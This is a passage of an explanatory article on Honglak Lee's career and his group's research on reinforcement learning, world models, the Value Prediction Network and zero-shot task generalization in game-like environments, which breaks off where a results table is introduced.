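# Honglak Lee's research on reinforcement learning, world models and AI agents

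## Honglak Lee and the ideas behind his work on agents

Honglak Lee is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve from data instead of following hand-written rules. He is a professor of computer science and engineering at the University of Michigan and co-head of LG AI Research, the artificial intelligence institute of the South Korean conglomerate LG Group. Much of his research concerns how computers can learn useful descriptions of images and other raw data. Since at least 2014, he and his students have also published on agents, which are programs that observe a situation, act in it, and observe the result.

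### Posts and collaborators

Lee earned his doctorate at Stanford under Andrew Ng in 2010, according to his University of Michigan biography, and joined the Michigan faculty the same year. In September 2016 he became a research scientist at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. When LG founded LG AI Research in December 2020, it hired him as its first Chief Scientist of AI, to develop core technology and set medium- and long-term strategy. Lee gave the date as 7 December on his University of Michigan news page and noted that his university role had not changed. He later led the Ann Arbor research centre, which LG AI Research describes as its first global research base.

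On 21 July 2025, LG AI Research made Lee joint head with Lim Woohyung, a specialist in machine learning and speech recognition. The Michigan page still lists Lee's previous post, "Executive VP and Chief Scientist". According to the Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Appoints Lee Honglak and Lim Woohyung as New Co-Heads*, Lee leads the research organisation in the United States and looks for talent abroad, while Lim runs the institute in Korea and its applied services. "Co-head" was still the title in September 2026, when Nam (2026), in *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models*, covered a public event at which both men spoke. The English text of LG AI Research's *LG Showcases EXAONE's Real-World Industry Impact and Latest AI Research*, from July 2026, uses "Co-President" for each of them, which looks like another translation of the same post.

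Lee did nearly all of his research on agents with others, and the person listed first on a machine learning paper normally did most of the work. For the early papers that person is usually Junhyuk Oh, then at Michigan. Oh and Lee worked on several of them with two Michigan colleagues, the reinforcement learning researcher Satinder Singh and the cognitive scientist Richard Lewis. Sungryull Sohn led the later work on tasks with many parts. Xiaoxiao Guo, Yijie Guo and Jongwook Choi also appear repeatedly in Lee's University of Michigan publication list, as do Danijar Hafner and Ofir Nachum from his years at Google.

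### Reinforcement learning in a small game

Reinforcement learning means training an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward over time. For example, an agent might start on square 2 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. A coin worth 2 points lies on square 1 and a coin worth 10 points on square 5, and taking either coin ends the game. At each step the agent receives an observation (the number of its square), chooses an action (left or right) and receives a reward (the points from that move, usually zero). The rule it uses to choose actions, such as "always go right", is its policy. Nobody tells the agent which direction is correct, so it has to learn from the points alone.

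To compare policies, one needs a single number for a whole run of rewards. The usual choice is the discounted sum, in which each further step of delay shrinks a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. With γ = 0.9, going left from square 2 earns 2 at once. Going right earns nothing for two steps and then 10, which is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so right is better. With γ = 0.4, going right is worth only 1.6, so left is better. The designer chooses γ, which determines how much weight the agent gives to later rewards.

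The value of a situation is the discounted sum an agent expects from there on. The Q-value is slightly more specific. It is the expected discounted sum if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows its policy π afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

An action's Q-value depends on the policy the agent follows afterward. If the agent keeps going right, stepping right from square 2 has a Q-value of 8.1. If it goes left from then on, the same step only delays the small coin by two moves, and its Q-value is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62.

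Q-learning, a method from the 1980s, estimates the Q-values of the best policy without knowing that policy beforehand. After each move, the agent shifts its old estimate towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest Q-value available in the new square. Suppose all estimates start at zero. The first time the agent moves from square 4 onto the large coin, it learns that "right from 4" is worth 10. On a later visit, "right from 3" rises towards 0.9 × 10 = 9, and after that "right from 2" rises towards 8.1. The coin's value spreads backwards one square at a time, but only once the agent has reached the coin. If the agent finds the small coin early and then always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will go left forever, so these methods include some random moves.

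### How DQN learns from screen images

A table of six numbers is enough for the corridor, one for each of the two actions in the three squares where the agent still has a choice. A video game has far too many possible screens for such a table. DQN, or Deep Q-Network, replaces the table with a neural network. For *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Volodymyr Mnih led a team at DeepMind, including Wierstra and Riedmiller, that trained a network to estimate future rewards from raw pixels. He also led a larger study in 2015, which applied one network design to 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s.

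The screen measures 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. Before the network receives an image, the program turns it grey and shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84 (*Learning to Play*, 2026). The input is the last four frames, because the direction a ball is moving can't be seen in a single frame. Convolutional layers, which detect the same visual pattern wherever it occurs in an image, feed a final layer with one output for each joystick action. Each output is a Q-value, and the policy takes the action with the largest one (*Back to Basics*, 2018). Every action is random at the start of training, and the random share then falls to one in ten.

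The reward is the change in the game's score, reduced to −1, 0 or +1. This lets the same training settings work for games with very different scoring, but it also makes large and small gains count the same. In the corridor, both coins would count as 1. The far coin would be worth 0.81 after discounting, so an agent trained this way would walk left to the 2-point coin.

Training follows the Q-learning rule, with the network's weights θ in place of table entries. For each remembered move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the program adjusts θ to reduce the squared error

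$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^{-}) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

DQN uses two techniques to keep training stable. First, the weights θ⁻ come from a frozen copy of the network that is updated only occasionally. Without this copy, the target would move with every adjustment, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. Second, DQN uses experience replay, which stores past moves and trains the network on random samples of them, because most deep learning methods assume independent examples and successive frames of a game are nearly identical. Performance fell severely when the developers turned replay off, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*. They reported scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the performance of a professional games tester.

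Games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, remained hard for DQN. It would have much the same trouble in a corridor several hundred squares long with its only coin at the far end, because an agent moving at random would almost never reach the coin and would have no reward to learn from until it did. Much of the work by Lee's group deals with this problem or with a related one, which is that a trained DQN can play only the game it practised.

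### World models, subtasks and language

DQN is model-free, meaning that it learns to act without a model of its environment. It outputs the number 9 for "right from square 3" but does not represent the fact that the move leads to square 4. A model-based agent learns or uses such facts, and can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model before it moves. A learned model of this kind is called a world model. It predicts the results of the agent's actions as images, internal states (compressed descriptions that the network learns) or rewards.

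If someone swaps the two coins, the model-free agent has to relearn its Q-values from new experience. The model-based agent can plan a new route using what it has already learned about the corridor, once its model includes the swap. In principle, one world model can therefore serve many goals. But prediction errors accumulate over a long plan. If each predicted step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, a 100-step plan has only about a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors. In 2014 Xiaoxiao Guo, with Singh, Lee and others, avoided this problem by planning with the Atari emulator itself, which makes no errors. The planner was slow, so they used its choices to train a fast network. An agent outside a game has no emulator, so it would need to learn its model.

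Planning in single joystick moves also becomes infeasible as tasks get longer, and people plan in larger pieces. A subtask is a reusable piece of a larger task, such as picking up a given object. If the 10-point coin is behind a locked door and the key is somewhere else, the game has three subtasks, which are getting the key, opening the door and taking the coin. They must be done in that order because the door will not open without the key. An agent that has mastered each subtask separately might handle a new arrangement of them with no further practice.

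Zero-shot generalization is performing a task not seen in training, without further training on it. The agent usually still needs a description of the new task to know what to do. The term covers tasks of very different difficulty, and success at one kind is weak evidence of success at another. For example, an agent that has practised "pick up the key" and "visit the door" may get the instruction "visit the key", a new pairing of familiar words. It may also get a list of instructions longer than any in its training, or a map it has never seen.

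Language-model agents approach the same problem differently. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a passage. In a language-model agent, the model repeatedly reads an observation and chooses the next action. On a shopping website, the observation might be the text of the page and the action "click the second result". The policy is the model together with its prompt, the instructions and other text it receives, and the agent may need no reward training in that environment. A trajectory is the record of what an agent observed, did and was rewarded for during one attempt. DQN uses the moves in a trajectory to adjust its weights, while a language model can take in a written trajectory, or advice drawn from one, as part of its prompt.

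### The order of the work

Lee's research moved from predicting video frames to tasks made up of subtasks, and then to language-model agents. *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2015) describes networks trained to predict future frames from past frames and the player's actions. In 2017 Oh, Singh and Lee presented the Value Prediction Network, which plans with predicted rewards and values instead of images. In another 2017 study, with Pushmeet Kohli, agents carried out instructions they had not seen in training. In 2018 Sohn, Oh and Lee studied tasks represented as graphs showing which subtasks depend on others, and in 2020 Sohn and others had agents infer those dependencies. Lee also continued to work on world models, partly through Google, and co-authored Hafner's 2019 paper on planning from pixels with learned internal states.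 His work on language-model agents in the 2020s includes AutoGuide (2024), a method that turns past trajectories into written guidelines.

Lee's plans for LG draw on the same ideas. In *Opening the Next Chapter with New Leadership*, an LG AI Research interview after his appointment, he said his priorities included industry-specific world models, as well as autonomous agents that break a goal into smaller tasks and use tools to carry them out. In March 2026, he told LG employees that such systems should solve customers' problems and not merely score well on benchmarks, according to LG AI Research's *LG AI Insight 2026 A Field Report*.

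### Three kinds of evidence

The basic experiment for the world models tests prediction in a game. Researchers give the model some real frames and a list of actions, then let it predict frame after frame from its own output. They compare the predictions with the game's actual frames by average squared pixel difference, which gives almost no weight to a bullet a few pixels wide, even if that bullet ends the game. Oh and colleagues therefore also tested control. In one test, DQN plays from predicted frames instead of real ones, so its score measures whether the predictions preserve what a player needs, though neither the prediction tests nor the control tests give the agent a new task.

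Tests on held-out tasks in simulated worlds address that gap. The researchers withhold some instructions, maps or combinations of subtasks during training, then measure how often the agent completes the withheld tasks or how much reward it collects. The great strength of this method is that the researchers build the world, so they know exactly what the agent has not seen. A high success rate means more when the withheld tasks differ more from the practised ones, and less when the designers have supplied more of the solution, for example by giving the agent a clean list of the available subtasks so that it doesn't have to find them.

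Benchmarks for language-model agents use a fixed set of tasks, such as finding and ordering an item on a copy of a shopping site, and check whether the agent reached the required result. The score is typically the share of tasks completed. It reflects the combined performance of the language model, prompt, tools and any added method. To measure the method's contribution, researchers have to run the same language model with and without it on the same tasks. It is harder to establish that a task is new to the agent than in a simulated world, because the model's training text may well have included similar websites or discussions of the benchmark. The comparison also goes out of date quickly, because a method that helped a weak language model one year may add little to a stronger one the next.

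## Experiments on predicting the results of actions

In Seaquest, an Atari game set under water, pushing the joystick left moves the submarine left but doesn't change how the fish move. A network that predicts the next screen has to distinguish movement caused by the player's action from movement that would happen anyway. In 2015, Oh and colleagues built such a network and tested whether a player could rely on its predictions.

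### How the network predicts a frame

The network encodes the last four full-colour frames as a list of 2,048 numbers called features, then transforms this list according to the chosen action. It decodes the new list into an image using layers that work like convolutions in reverse, expanding a small grid into a large one. To predict further ahead, the program feeds the predicted frame back in as if it were real, along with the next action.

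The most direct way to include the action would be a separate table of weights for each one. Every table would connect 2,048 old features to 2,048 new ones, so a game with 18 actions would need 2,048 × 2,048 × 18 weights, or about 75.5 million. Oh and colleagues used a cheaper formula:

$$h^{dec} = W^{dec}\left(W^{enc}h^{enc} \odot W^{a}a\right) + b$$

Here $h^{enc}$ is the list of features before the action and $h^{dec}$ is the list after it. The action $a$ is a list of 18 numbers, with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 everywhere else, and $b$ is a constant adjustment. The matrix $W^{enc}$ turns the features into 2,048 intermediate numbers, or factors. $W^{a}a$ gives one multiplier for each factor, depending on the action, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. $W^{dec}$ then turns the rescaled factors back into features. The two large matrices have about 4.2 million weights each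 and $W^{a}$ has 36,864, for a total of 8.4 million, about a ninth of the original number.

All the actions share the two large matrices, so whatever the network learns about fish while the submarine is going left also applies when it goes right. After training on Seaquest, the multipliers for "up" and "up and fire" were similar, while those for opposite directions were negatively correlated. The training did not specify which object the player controlled. But when Oh and colleagues ran the network with only the 40 per cent or so of factors whose multipliers varied most between actions, the submarine moved and the rest of the picture turned into a featureless average. With only the remaining factors, the fish moved and the submarine stayed where it was.

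Training minimised the squared difference between predicted frames $\hat{x}$ and real frames $x$, averaged over $K$ steps of prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_K = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|\hat{x}^{(i)}_{t+k} - x^{(i)}_{t+k}\right\|^2$$

The sums over $i$ and $t$ run through the recorded games and the time steps within them. A network trained only to predict one step from real frames does not learn to continue from its own slightly wrong output, so $K$ was increased from 1 to 3 and then to 5. The increase was made in stages because starting with $K = 5$ made training unstable.

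### What the predictions were good for

The experiment covered the games Seaquest, Space Invaders, Freeway, Q\*bert and Ms Pacman. For each game, a DQN that made 30 per cent of its moves at random produced about 500,000 frames for training and 50,000 for testing. Each step lasted four screen frames, so 15 steps equalled one second of play.

Predictions stayed plausible for 30 to 500 steps, or roughly 2 to 33 seconds, depending on the game. In Freeway, the player's character crosses the top of the screen and reappears at the bottom. The network still predicted this jump after more than 250 steps, though it had trained on only five steps.

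Small objects and random events caused most of the errors. The network often lost the bullets in Space Invaders, which are so small that they barely affect the squared error. In Seaquest, fish and divers enter from either side at random, so the network drew new ones with plausible shapes and movements that didn't match the ones that actually appeared. The invaders in Space Invaders move only once every nine steps, and a network given four frames can't predict when. A second version, with a recurrent memory that carries information from frame to frame, did better at this but sometimes misplaced objects by a pixel or two. In one maze, this error left the player's character just short of a crossroads, so it couldn't turn when the real one did.

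The control test, in which a DQN plays from predicted frames, showed that pixel error is a poor measure of how useful the predictions are for playing. Oh and colleagues compared their network with one that never received the action. The second network predicted the other objects well but not the player's character. Since the character covers little of the screen, the difference in squared error between the networks was small in every game except Seaquest. But the DQN scored much better with predictions from the network that received the action. With those predictions, it stayed well above random play in three of the five games even when it went 100 steps, nearly seven seconds, without a real frame.

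In another experiment, the model helped a new DQN learn by replacing its random exploratory moves. The program predicted the next frame for every available action, compared each prediction with the most recent frames (200 in Q\*bert and 20 in the other games), and took the action whose predicted frame was least similar to them. The table gives the average scores after training, including those for a version that used the real emulator to look one step ahead.

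| Exploration | Seaquest | Space Invaders | Freeway | Q\*bert | Ms Pacman |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 13,119 | 698 | 30.9 | 3,876 | 2,281 |
| Guided by the learned model | 13,265 | 681 | 32.2 | 8,238 | 2,522 |
| Guided by the emulator | 13,002 | 708 | 32.2 | 7,969 | 2,702 |

The score in Q\*bert more than doubled, though DeepMind's larger 2015 DQN had reached 10,596 with ordinary random exploration. Freeway and Ms Pacman improved a little, and the differences in Seaquest and Space Invaders are within the margin of error. Guidance from the emulator worked about as well as guidance from the learned model, so where guidance failed to help, prediction errors were probably not the reason. Seeking unfamiliar screens isn't much use in some games.

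The DQN reacted to one predicted situation at a time, and the exploration method looked only one step ahead, so neither planned over multiple steps. The network couldn't have compared plans because it predicted no rewards. *A Deep Learning Approach for Joint Video Frame and Reward Prediction* (Leibfried, Kushman and Hofmann, 2017) added a reward output to it. The predicted total reward was exactly right about 80 per cent of the time after 51 steps in Freeway, but only about 40 per cent of the time after 26 steps in Seaquest. Leibfried and colleagues attributed the Seaquest errors to the random arrival of fish. The recorded player had fired at fish in the real game, but the fish in the predicted game were in different places, so the shots missed and the model predicted too little reward.

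### Planning without images

Predicting every pixel seems wasteful if an agent only needs to know which plan earns the most reward. In *Value Prediction Network*, Oh, Singh and Lee (2017) kept the encoder and the action-dependent transformation but removed the decoder. Their network turns the observation into an internal state $s$. For each option $o$, meaning an action that may last several moves, such as walking to the next junction, it predicts the reward $r$, the discount γ for the time taken, and the next internal state $s'$. Another part estimates the value $V(s')$. Training only requires the internal state to give the right rewards, discounts and values several steps ahead, so it doesn't have to look like a screen.

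The planning rule combines estimates from different depths. With a depth of $d$ steps,

$$Q^d(s,o) = r + \gamma V^d(s')$$

$$V^d(s) = \frac{1}{d}V(s) + \frac{d-1}{d}\max_o Q^{d-1}(s,o) \quad \text{for } d>1$$

and $V^1(s)$ is just the direct estimate $V(s)$. In the five-square corridor with a 10-point coin at the right-hand end, suppose the network has learned that square 4 is worth 10 but wrongly estimates square 3 at 5. With γ = 0.9, one-step planning values a move right from square 2 at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Two-step planning also considers the next move right, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. It averages 5 and 9 to get 7, and so values the first move at 6.3. The correct figure is 8.1. Looking ahead has repaired part of the error, and averaging limits the damage if the deeper prediction is the wrong one. VPN also uses these planned values as targets in training, so better predictions lead to better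 lessons.

Predicting values has the clearest advantage over predicting images when the future is random. Suppose a coin worth 10 points is about to appear on the left or the right, with equal probability, and the agent will see it before choosing where to go. The agent gets the coin either way, so the average value is 10. A network trained to minimize squared error when predicting a single image does best by predicting the average image, which has a half-bright coin on each side. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the brightness of the two positions, and suppose the agent values an image at $10 \times \max(x_L, x_R)$. This formula gives the correct value of 10 for both real images, but only 10 × 0.5 = 5 for the average image. In general, the value of the average image, $V(\mathbb{E}[x])$, differs from the average value, $\mathbb{E}[V(x)]$. VPN trains directly on the returns that follow, so it can learn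 the average value without predicting an image.

Oh and colleagues tested this in a task called Collect. The agent has 20 steps to collect as many of eight goals as it can in a 10 by 10 maze, whose layout changes each time. Each goal earns 2 points and each step loses 0.2. In the random version, each goal has a 30 per cent chance of moving at every step, and the agent's moves sometimes repeat. One comparison method, an image-prediction network, planned in the same way as VPN but predicted the next observation.

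| Method | Without randomness | With randomness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always take the nearest goal | 8.61 | 7.58 |
| Exhaustive search for the best route | 9.71 | 7.64 |
| DQN | 8.66 | 7.85 |
| VPN, one step | 8.94 | 7.84 |
| Image prediction, five steps | 9.30 | 7.55 |
| VPN, five steps | 9.29 | 8.11 |

Without randomness, both planners closed a little over 60 per cent of the gap between the simple nearest-goal rule and the best possible route, while DQN closed about 5 per cent. With randomness, VPN came first and image prediction scored below even the nearest-goal rule. The exhaustive search assumes that nothing moves by itself, so it isn't an upper limit in that column. VPN's lead over DQN was only 0.26 points, about an eighth of a goal. The comparison with one-step VPN is more informative, because the two versions differ only in how far they look ahead.

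This experiment is weaker evidence against predicting images in general, because the model used for comparison had to predict a single image. A model that could draw the coin on the left in half of its predictions and on the right in the other half would not have produced the blur.

In Atari, VPN planned three option-steps (half a second) ahead and beat a DQN of similar size in 7 of 9 games. It scored 5,628 against 2,951 in Seaquest, but lost in Ms Pacman by 2,689 to 2,804. It's hard to say how much of VPN's advantage came from planning. Oh and colleagues suggested that looking ahead may have improved the choice of moves, but that predicting several future rewards may also have taught the network better features, or planning may have given it more accurate training targets. The scores also can't be compared directly between papers. The DQN in the 2015 exploration experiment scored 13,119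 in Seaquest, more than twice VPN's result, but under different settings.

### Two lines of later work

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, an agent Hafner developed with Lee and others. Its model was trained to reconstruct camera images as well as predict rewards, but the agent planned without reconstructing the images. The model's internal state has two parts. One carries information forward exactly, so the model can keep track of a cart that has rolled out of view. The other is drawn at random, so the model can represent several possible futures, and the agent didn't learn without it.

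To choose a move, PlaNet draws 1,000 random action sequences, each 12 steps long, and adds up the rewards the model predicts for each. It keeps the best 100, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for ten rounds. It then carries out only the first action before planning again. Each decision requires predicting about 120,000 states, which would be very slow if each state were an image. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) cut the 1,000 sequences to 128 in one comparison because the other models were too slow for the original settings.

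Hafner and colleagues compared PlaNet with D4PG, a strong model-free method, on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. PlaNet practised for 1,000 episodes and D4PG for 100,000. PlaNet scored higher at making a simulated cheetah run, with 662 against 524, and came close on most of the other tasks. It scored much lower at spinning an object with a finger, with 700 against 985. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the true simulator, the same planner still scored only 825 on that task. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the planner, which looked only 12 steps ahead and didn't estimate the value of what came afterwards.

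DeepMind's MuZero continued the other line of research. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) calls value prediction networks (VPN) "perhaps the closest precursor" to MuZero. Like VPN, MuZero plans in an internal state that need not resemble the screen. According to the paper, VPN differs in that it doesn't predict a policy and its search uses only predicted values. MuZero took its much stronger search from AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier board-game program. MuZero therefore drew only partly on VPN, and its results can't be credited to VPN.

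MuZero's results were far better. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and beat the previous best model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Atari, though, extra search during play helped only slightly, and a trained MuZero did well even when it chose moves directly from its predicted policy. That fits the suggestion that VPN's gains in Atari came partly because planning improved its training.

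### Images or values today

The advantage of predicting only rewards and values is that the model can ignore everything else, but rewards carry little information. In an interview with the TalkRL Podcast, Hafner granted that accurate reward prediction is enough in principle for a single task, but said that an agent that learns only from rewards throws away most of what it sees. A frame has thousands of pixels to learn from even when the score doesn't change. A model trained on one reward also isn't trained to track objects that don't affect that reward, which limits its use for new goals.

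Some direct evidence supports Hafner's side. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes a version of Dreamer, which is a successor to PlaNet, and an experiment that switched off each of the agent's sources of learning in turn. Its performance depended mostly on reconstructing observations and much less on predicting rewards and values. The agent was also the first to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft from scratch, with no human examples.

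Dreamer 4 learned from a fixed set of recordings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a model to predict compressed video, then taught it to predict actions and rewards, and finally let the agent practise inside the model. Only a small share of the video needed labels for the keys the player pressed. The agent obtained diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practising in the real game. It also learns to estimate the value of what lies beyond its imagined futures, so the old choice between predicting images and predicting values is now less strict.

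Video models can meanwhile now generate worlds that people can explore. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest such model in October 2026, an interactive simulation that runs in real time with sound. A convincing simulation isn't necessarily good for training an agent. In 2025, Hafner and colleagues wrote that Genie 4's predecessor, Genie 3, still had trouble with the exact physics of contact between objects, which an agent needs to learn to use a tool.

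Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, says it is an open question whether more realistic simulators lead to better policies. Zhu also describes Fast-WAM, a robot-control model that learns to predict video during training but chooses actions without generating any. It performs about as well as models that also generate video when choosing actions. So a world model can be useful for training an agent, even if the agent never plans with it.

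### What tests in games can show

In a game, researchers can replace a learned model with the emulator, which gives the true results of actions, as in the Q\*bert and finger-spinning experiments. This lets them tell whether a failure comes from the model, the planner or the approach to exploration. They can't run the same test on a robot's model of a kitchen, because they have no perfect model to replace it with. In a game, they can also add randomness while keeping everything else the same, as in Collect.

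A game score doesn't show how well a model will do in situations unlike those it learned from. In 2015, the same DQN produced the training and test frames, so the tests measured prediction only for that DQN's way of playing. An agent that plans will go wherever the model predicts a high reward, including places where the prediction is wrong. Zhu points out that errors in the regions an agent visits can matter more than larger errors elsewhere, and an average over recorded play does not separate the two. PlaNet's results also depended on its training data. When it learned only from random movements, it failed at three of the six tasks, and it needed recordings of its own attempts to solve them.

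Practice in games also costs almost nothing. MuZero used about 20 billion frames for each Atari game in its main experiment, which is more than ten years of play at normal speed. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues that the cost of acting is now the main obstacle in fields such as robotics, and that agents should do most of their practice inside learned models. PlaNet's training on 1,000 episodes and Dreamer 4's training on fixed recordings are more relevant to that proposal than a record score. The proposal also requires a model that stays accurate where mistakes are expensive, which Minecraft does not test because a failed attempt there has no real consequences.

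## Experiments on unseen tasks and longer instructions

The Value Prediction Network was tested in unseen mazes, but its task was the same in each. In *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Singh and colleagues (2017) built an agent that also had to handle new tasks, given as unfamiliar instructions or longer lists of instructions. They tested it in a three-dimensional world based on Minecraft.

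### Learning new skills by analogy

The agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. It can move, look around, pick up the object in front of it or turn that object into ice. The walls and objects are in different places in every episode.

One neural network performs all the skills. It takes an action and an object, such as "pick up" and "pig", as parameters and outputs the next move and whether the task is finished. Three actions (visit, pick up and transform) and six kinds of object make 18 skills. The agent practised 12 of them, two for each kind of object. For example, it practised visiting and transforming sheep but not picking them up.

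The network converts each pair of parameters $g$ into a list of numbers $\varphi(g)$, called an embedding, which controls how it responds to the image. Ordinary practice does nothing to produce sensible numbers for "pick up sheep". Oh and colleagues therefore added a training objective that uses analogies, such as "visit pig" is to "visit sheep" as "pick up pig" is to "pick up sheep". If $\Delta(g_A,g_B)=\varphi(g_A)-\varphi(g_B)$ is the difference between two embeddings, the constraints are

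$$\|\Delta(g_A,g_B)-\Delta(g_C,g_D)\| \approx 0 \quad \text{if A is to B as C is to D}$$

$$\|\Delta(g_A,g_B)-\Delta(g_C,g_D)\| \geq \tau_{dis} \quad \text{if the analogy is false}$$

$$\|\Delta(g_A,g_B)\| \geq \tau_{diff} \quad \text{if A and B are different tasks}$$

The first constraint makes the difference between "visit" and "pick up" the same for every object. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with (1, 0) for "visit pig", (1, 3) for "pick up pig" and (4, 0) for "visit sheep". Then "pick up sheep" would have to be close to (4, 3), even though the agent had never tried it. The other constraints set minimum distances, $\tau_{dis}$ and $\tau_{diff}$. Without them, the network could satisfy the first constraint by giving every task the same embedding.

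| What was new in the test | Success without analogies | Success with analogies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Combination of action and object | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| Object for an action that depends on the object | 2.2% | 99.7% |
| Number of repetitions | 24.9% | 94.5% |

Both versions completed at least 97 per cent of the tasks they had practised, so the low scores come from a failure to generalize rather than poor basic skills.

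The analogies gave the agent more information in some tests than in others. For new combinations, they contained only the general fact that actions and objects are independent. The object-dependent test used the instruction "interact with", which meant picking up sheep, pigs and cats but transforming the other three kinds of object. The agent never practised this instruction on cats, and nothing about a cat's appearance reveals which group it belongs to, so the researchers supplied that information through analogies that paired cats with sheep. The 99.7 per cent result therefore shows that the network can use such a hint, but not that it can work out the grouping itself. For repetitions, the agent practised doing things one, three or five times, and the analogies supplied the arithmetic it needed for two, four, six and seven.

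### Following a list and interrupting it

A second network, the meta controller, reads a list of instructions such as "visit cat" and "pick up 2 pig" and sets the skill network's task. It keeps a pointer to the current instruction and can leave it in place or move it one line in either direction. The agent earns 1 point for completing the whole list in order and loses 0.1 for every step. It receives no signal when it completes a single instruction, so the controller has to track progress itself.

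Boxes that are not part of the instructions also appear, with a 3 per cent chance at each step, and transforming one earns 0.9 points. That is worth a detour of up to nine steps, but the box disappears after 20 steps. A controller that waits for each subtask to end may miss it, while one that reconsiders at every step has to make many more correct decisions before it gets any reward. Oh and colleagues let the controller learn when to reconsider. At each step it calculates whether to keep the current subtask or to update the pointer and choose again. In one recorded episode, a box appeared while the agent was collecting two pigs. The controller switched to the box at once, left the pointer on the pig instruction, and returned to the pigs afterwards.

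The agent trained on lists of up to four instructions and then received lists of 20. It completed 75 per cent of the long lists when they used instructions from training, and 56 per cent when the instructions were new. The alternatives did far worse:

- A single network without a separate skill network completed 1 per cent of the four-instruction lists and none of the long ones. It couldn't tell when it had finished an instruction such as "pick up 3 pig".
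- A controller that could change subtask only at the end of the current one completed 31 per cent of the short lists and none of the long ones. It often went looking for a box when there wasn't one, and then couldn't give up the search.
- A controller that reconsidered at every step completed 18 per cent of the long lists of new instructions. It tended to move on before it had finished the repetitions.

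The agent must complete every instruction on a list to succeed, so a 56 per cent success rate on lists of 20 unfamiliar instructions implies a much higher rate per instruction. If errors are independent and each instruction succeeds with probability $p$, then $p^{20}=0.56$ and $p$ is about 0.971. With familiar instructions, the agent completed 75 per cent of the long lists, or 98.6 per cent per instruction. On four-instruction lists it succeeded 95 per cent of the time, or 98.7 per cent per instruction, which predicts 77 per cent for lists of 20. The extra length therefore did little harm beyond giving the agent more chances to fail, while unfamiliar instructions doubled the error rate per instruction from about 1.4 to 2.9 per cent. Independence is only an approximation, because all 20 instructions share one time limit and a slow start leaves less time for the rest.

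Oh and colleagues repeated the experiment in a two-dimensional grid world, where the agent completed 81 per cent of long lists with familiar instructions and 40 per cent with new ones. Those averages cover only the best 10 of 20 training runs, so a typical run probably did worse. A hand-written program that followed the shortest path completed 99 per cent.

### Tasks that come without an order

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies*, Sohn, Oh and Lee (2018) gave their agent a subtask graph instead of a list of instructions. Often a person knows what they want and which subtasks depend on others, but not what to do next. The graph gives the reward and prerequisites for each subtask, and the prerequisites can combine AND, OR and NOT. The agent has limited time and must choose the order of the subtasks itself.

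Take a small graph in which either wood or coal is enough to light a furnace. Wood and coal earn 0.1 points each, lighting the furnace earns 1, and picking a flower earns 0.3 but leads to nothing else. An agent that always takes the largest immediate reward would start with the flower. Sohn and colleagues devised a rule that passes part of the furnace's reward back to its prerequisites. It credits half of each reward for making a subtask possible and half for doing it:

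$$\tilde{U}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i r_i\,(x_i+\tilde{e}_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for subtask $i$, $x_i$ is 1 if the agent has completed it and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde{e}_i$ measures how nearly its prerequisites are in place. The score of subtask $k$ is the rate at which $\tilde{U}$ rises with $x_k$:

$$\frac{\partial \tilde{U}}{\partial x_k}=\frac{1}{2}r_k+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i r_i\frac{\partial \tilde{e}_i}{\partial x_k}$$

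AND and OR jump between 0 and 1, so they have no useful slope, and the rule replaces them with smooth curves. A simple smooth OR for the furnace is $\tilde{e}=1-(1-x_{wood})(1-x_{coal})$, although the paper uses a different curve. At the start, wood and coal each score ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 1 = 0.55, against 0.15 for the flower. If the agent fetches coal, the slope for wood becomes zero, so wood's score falls to 0.05, and the furnace comes next with 0.5.

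This rule needs no training, but it ignores the map, so it might send the agent to distant coal when there is wood nearby. The full agent is a neural network that reads the graph and estimates from the map how long each subtask will take. It learned to imitate the rule and then improved through reinforcement learning. A version without the imitation stage scored only about 0.05 on a scale where 0 is a random choice among the available subtasks and 1 is the best possible order.

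The table uses the same scale for Playground, a grid world with randomly generated graphs. Training used 500 graphs with 13 subtasks in four layers, and all the test graphs were new.

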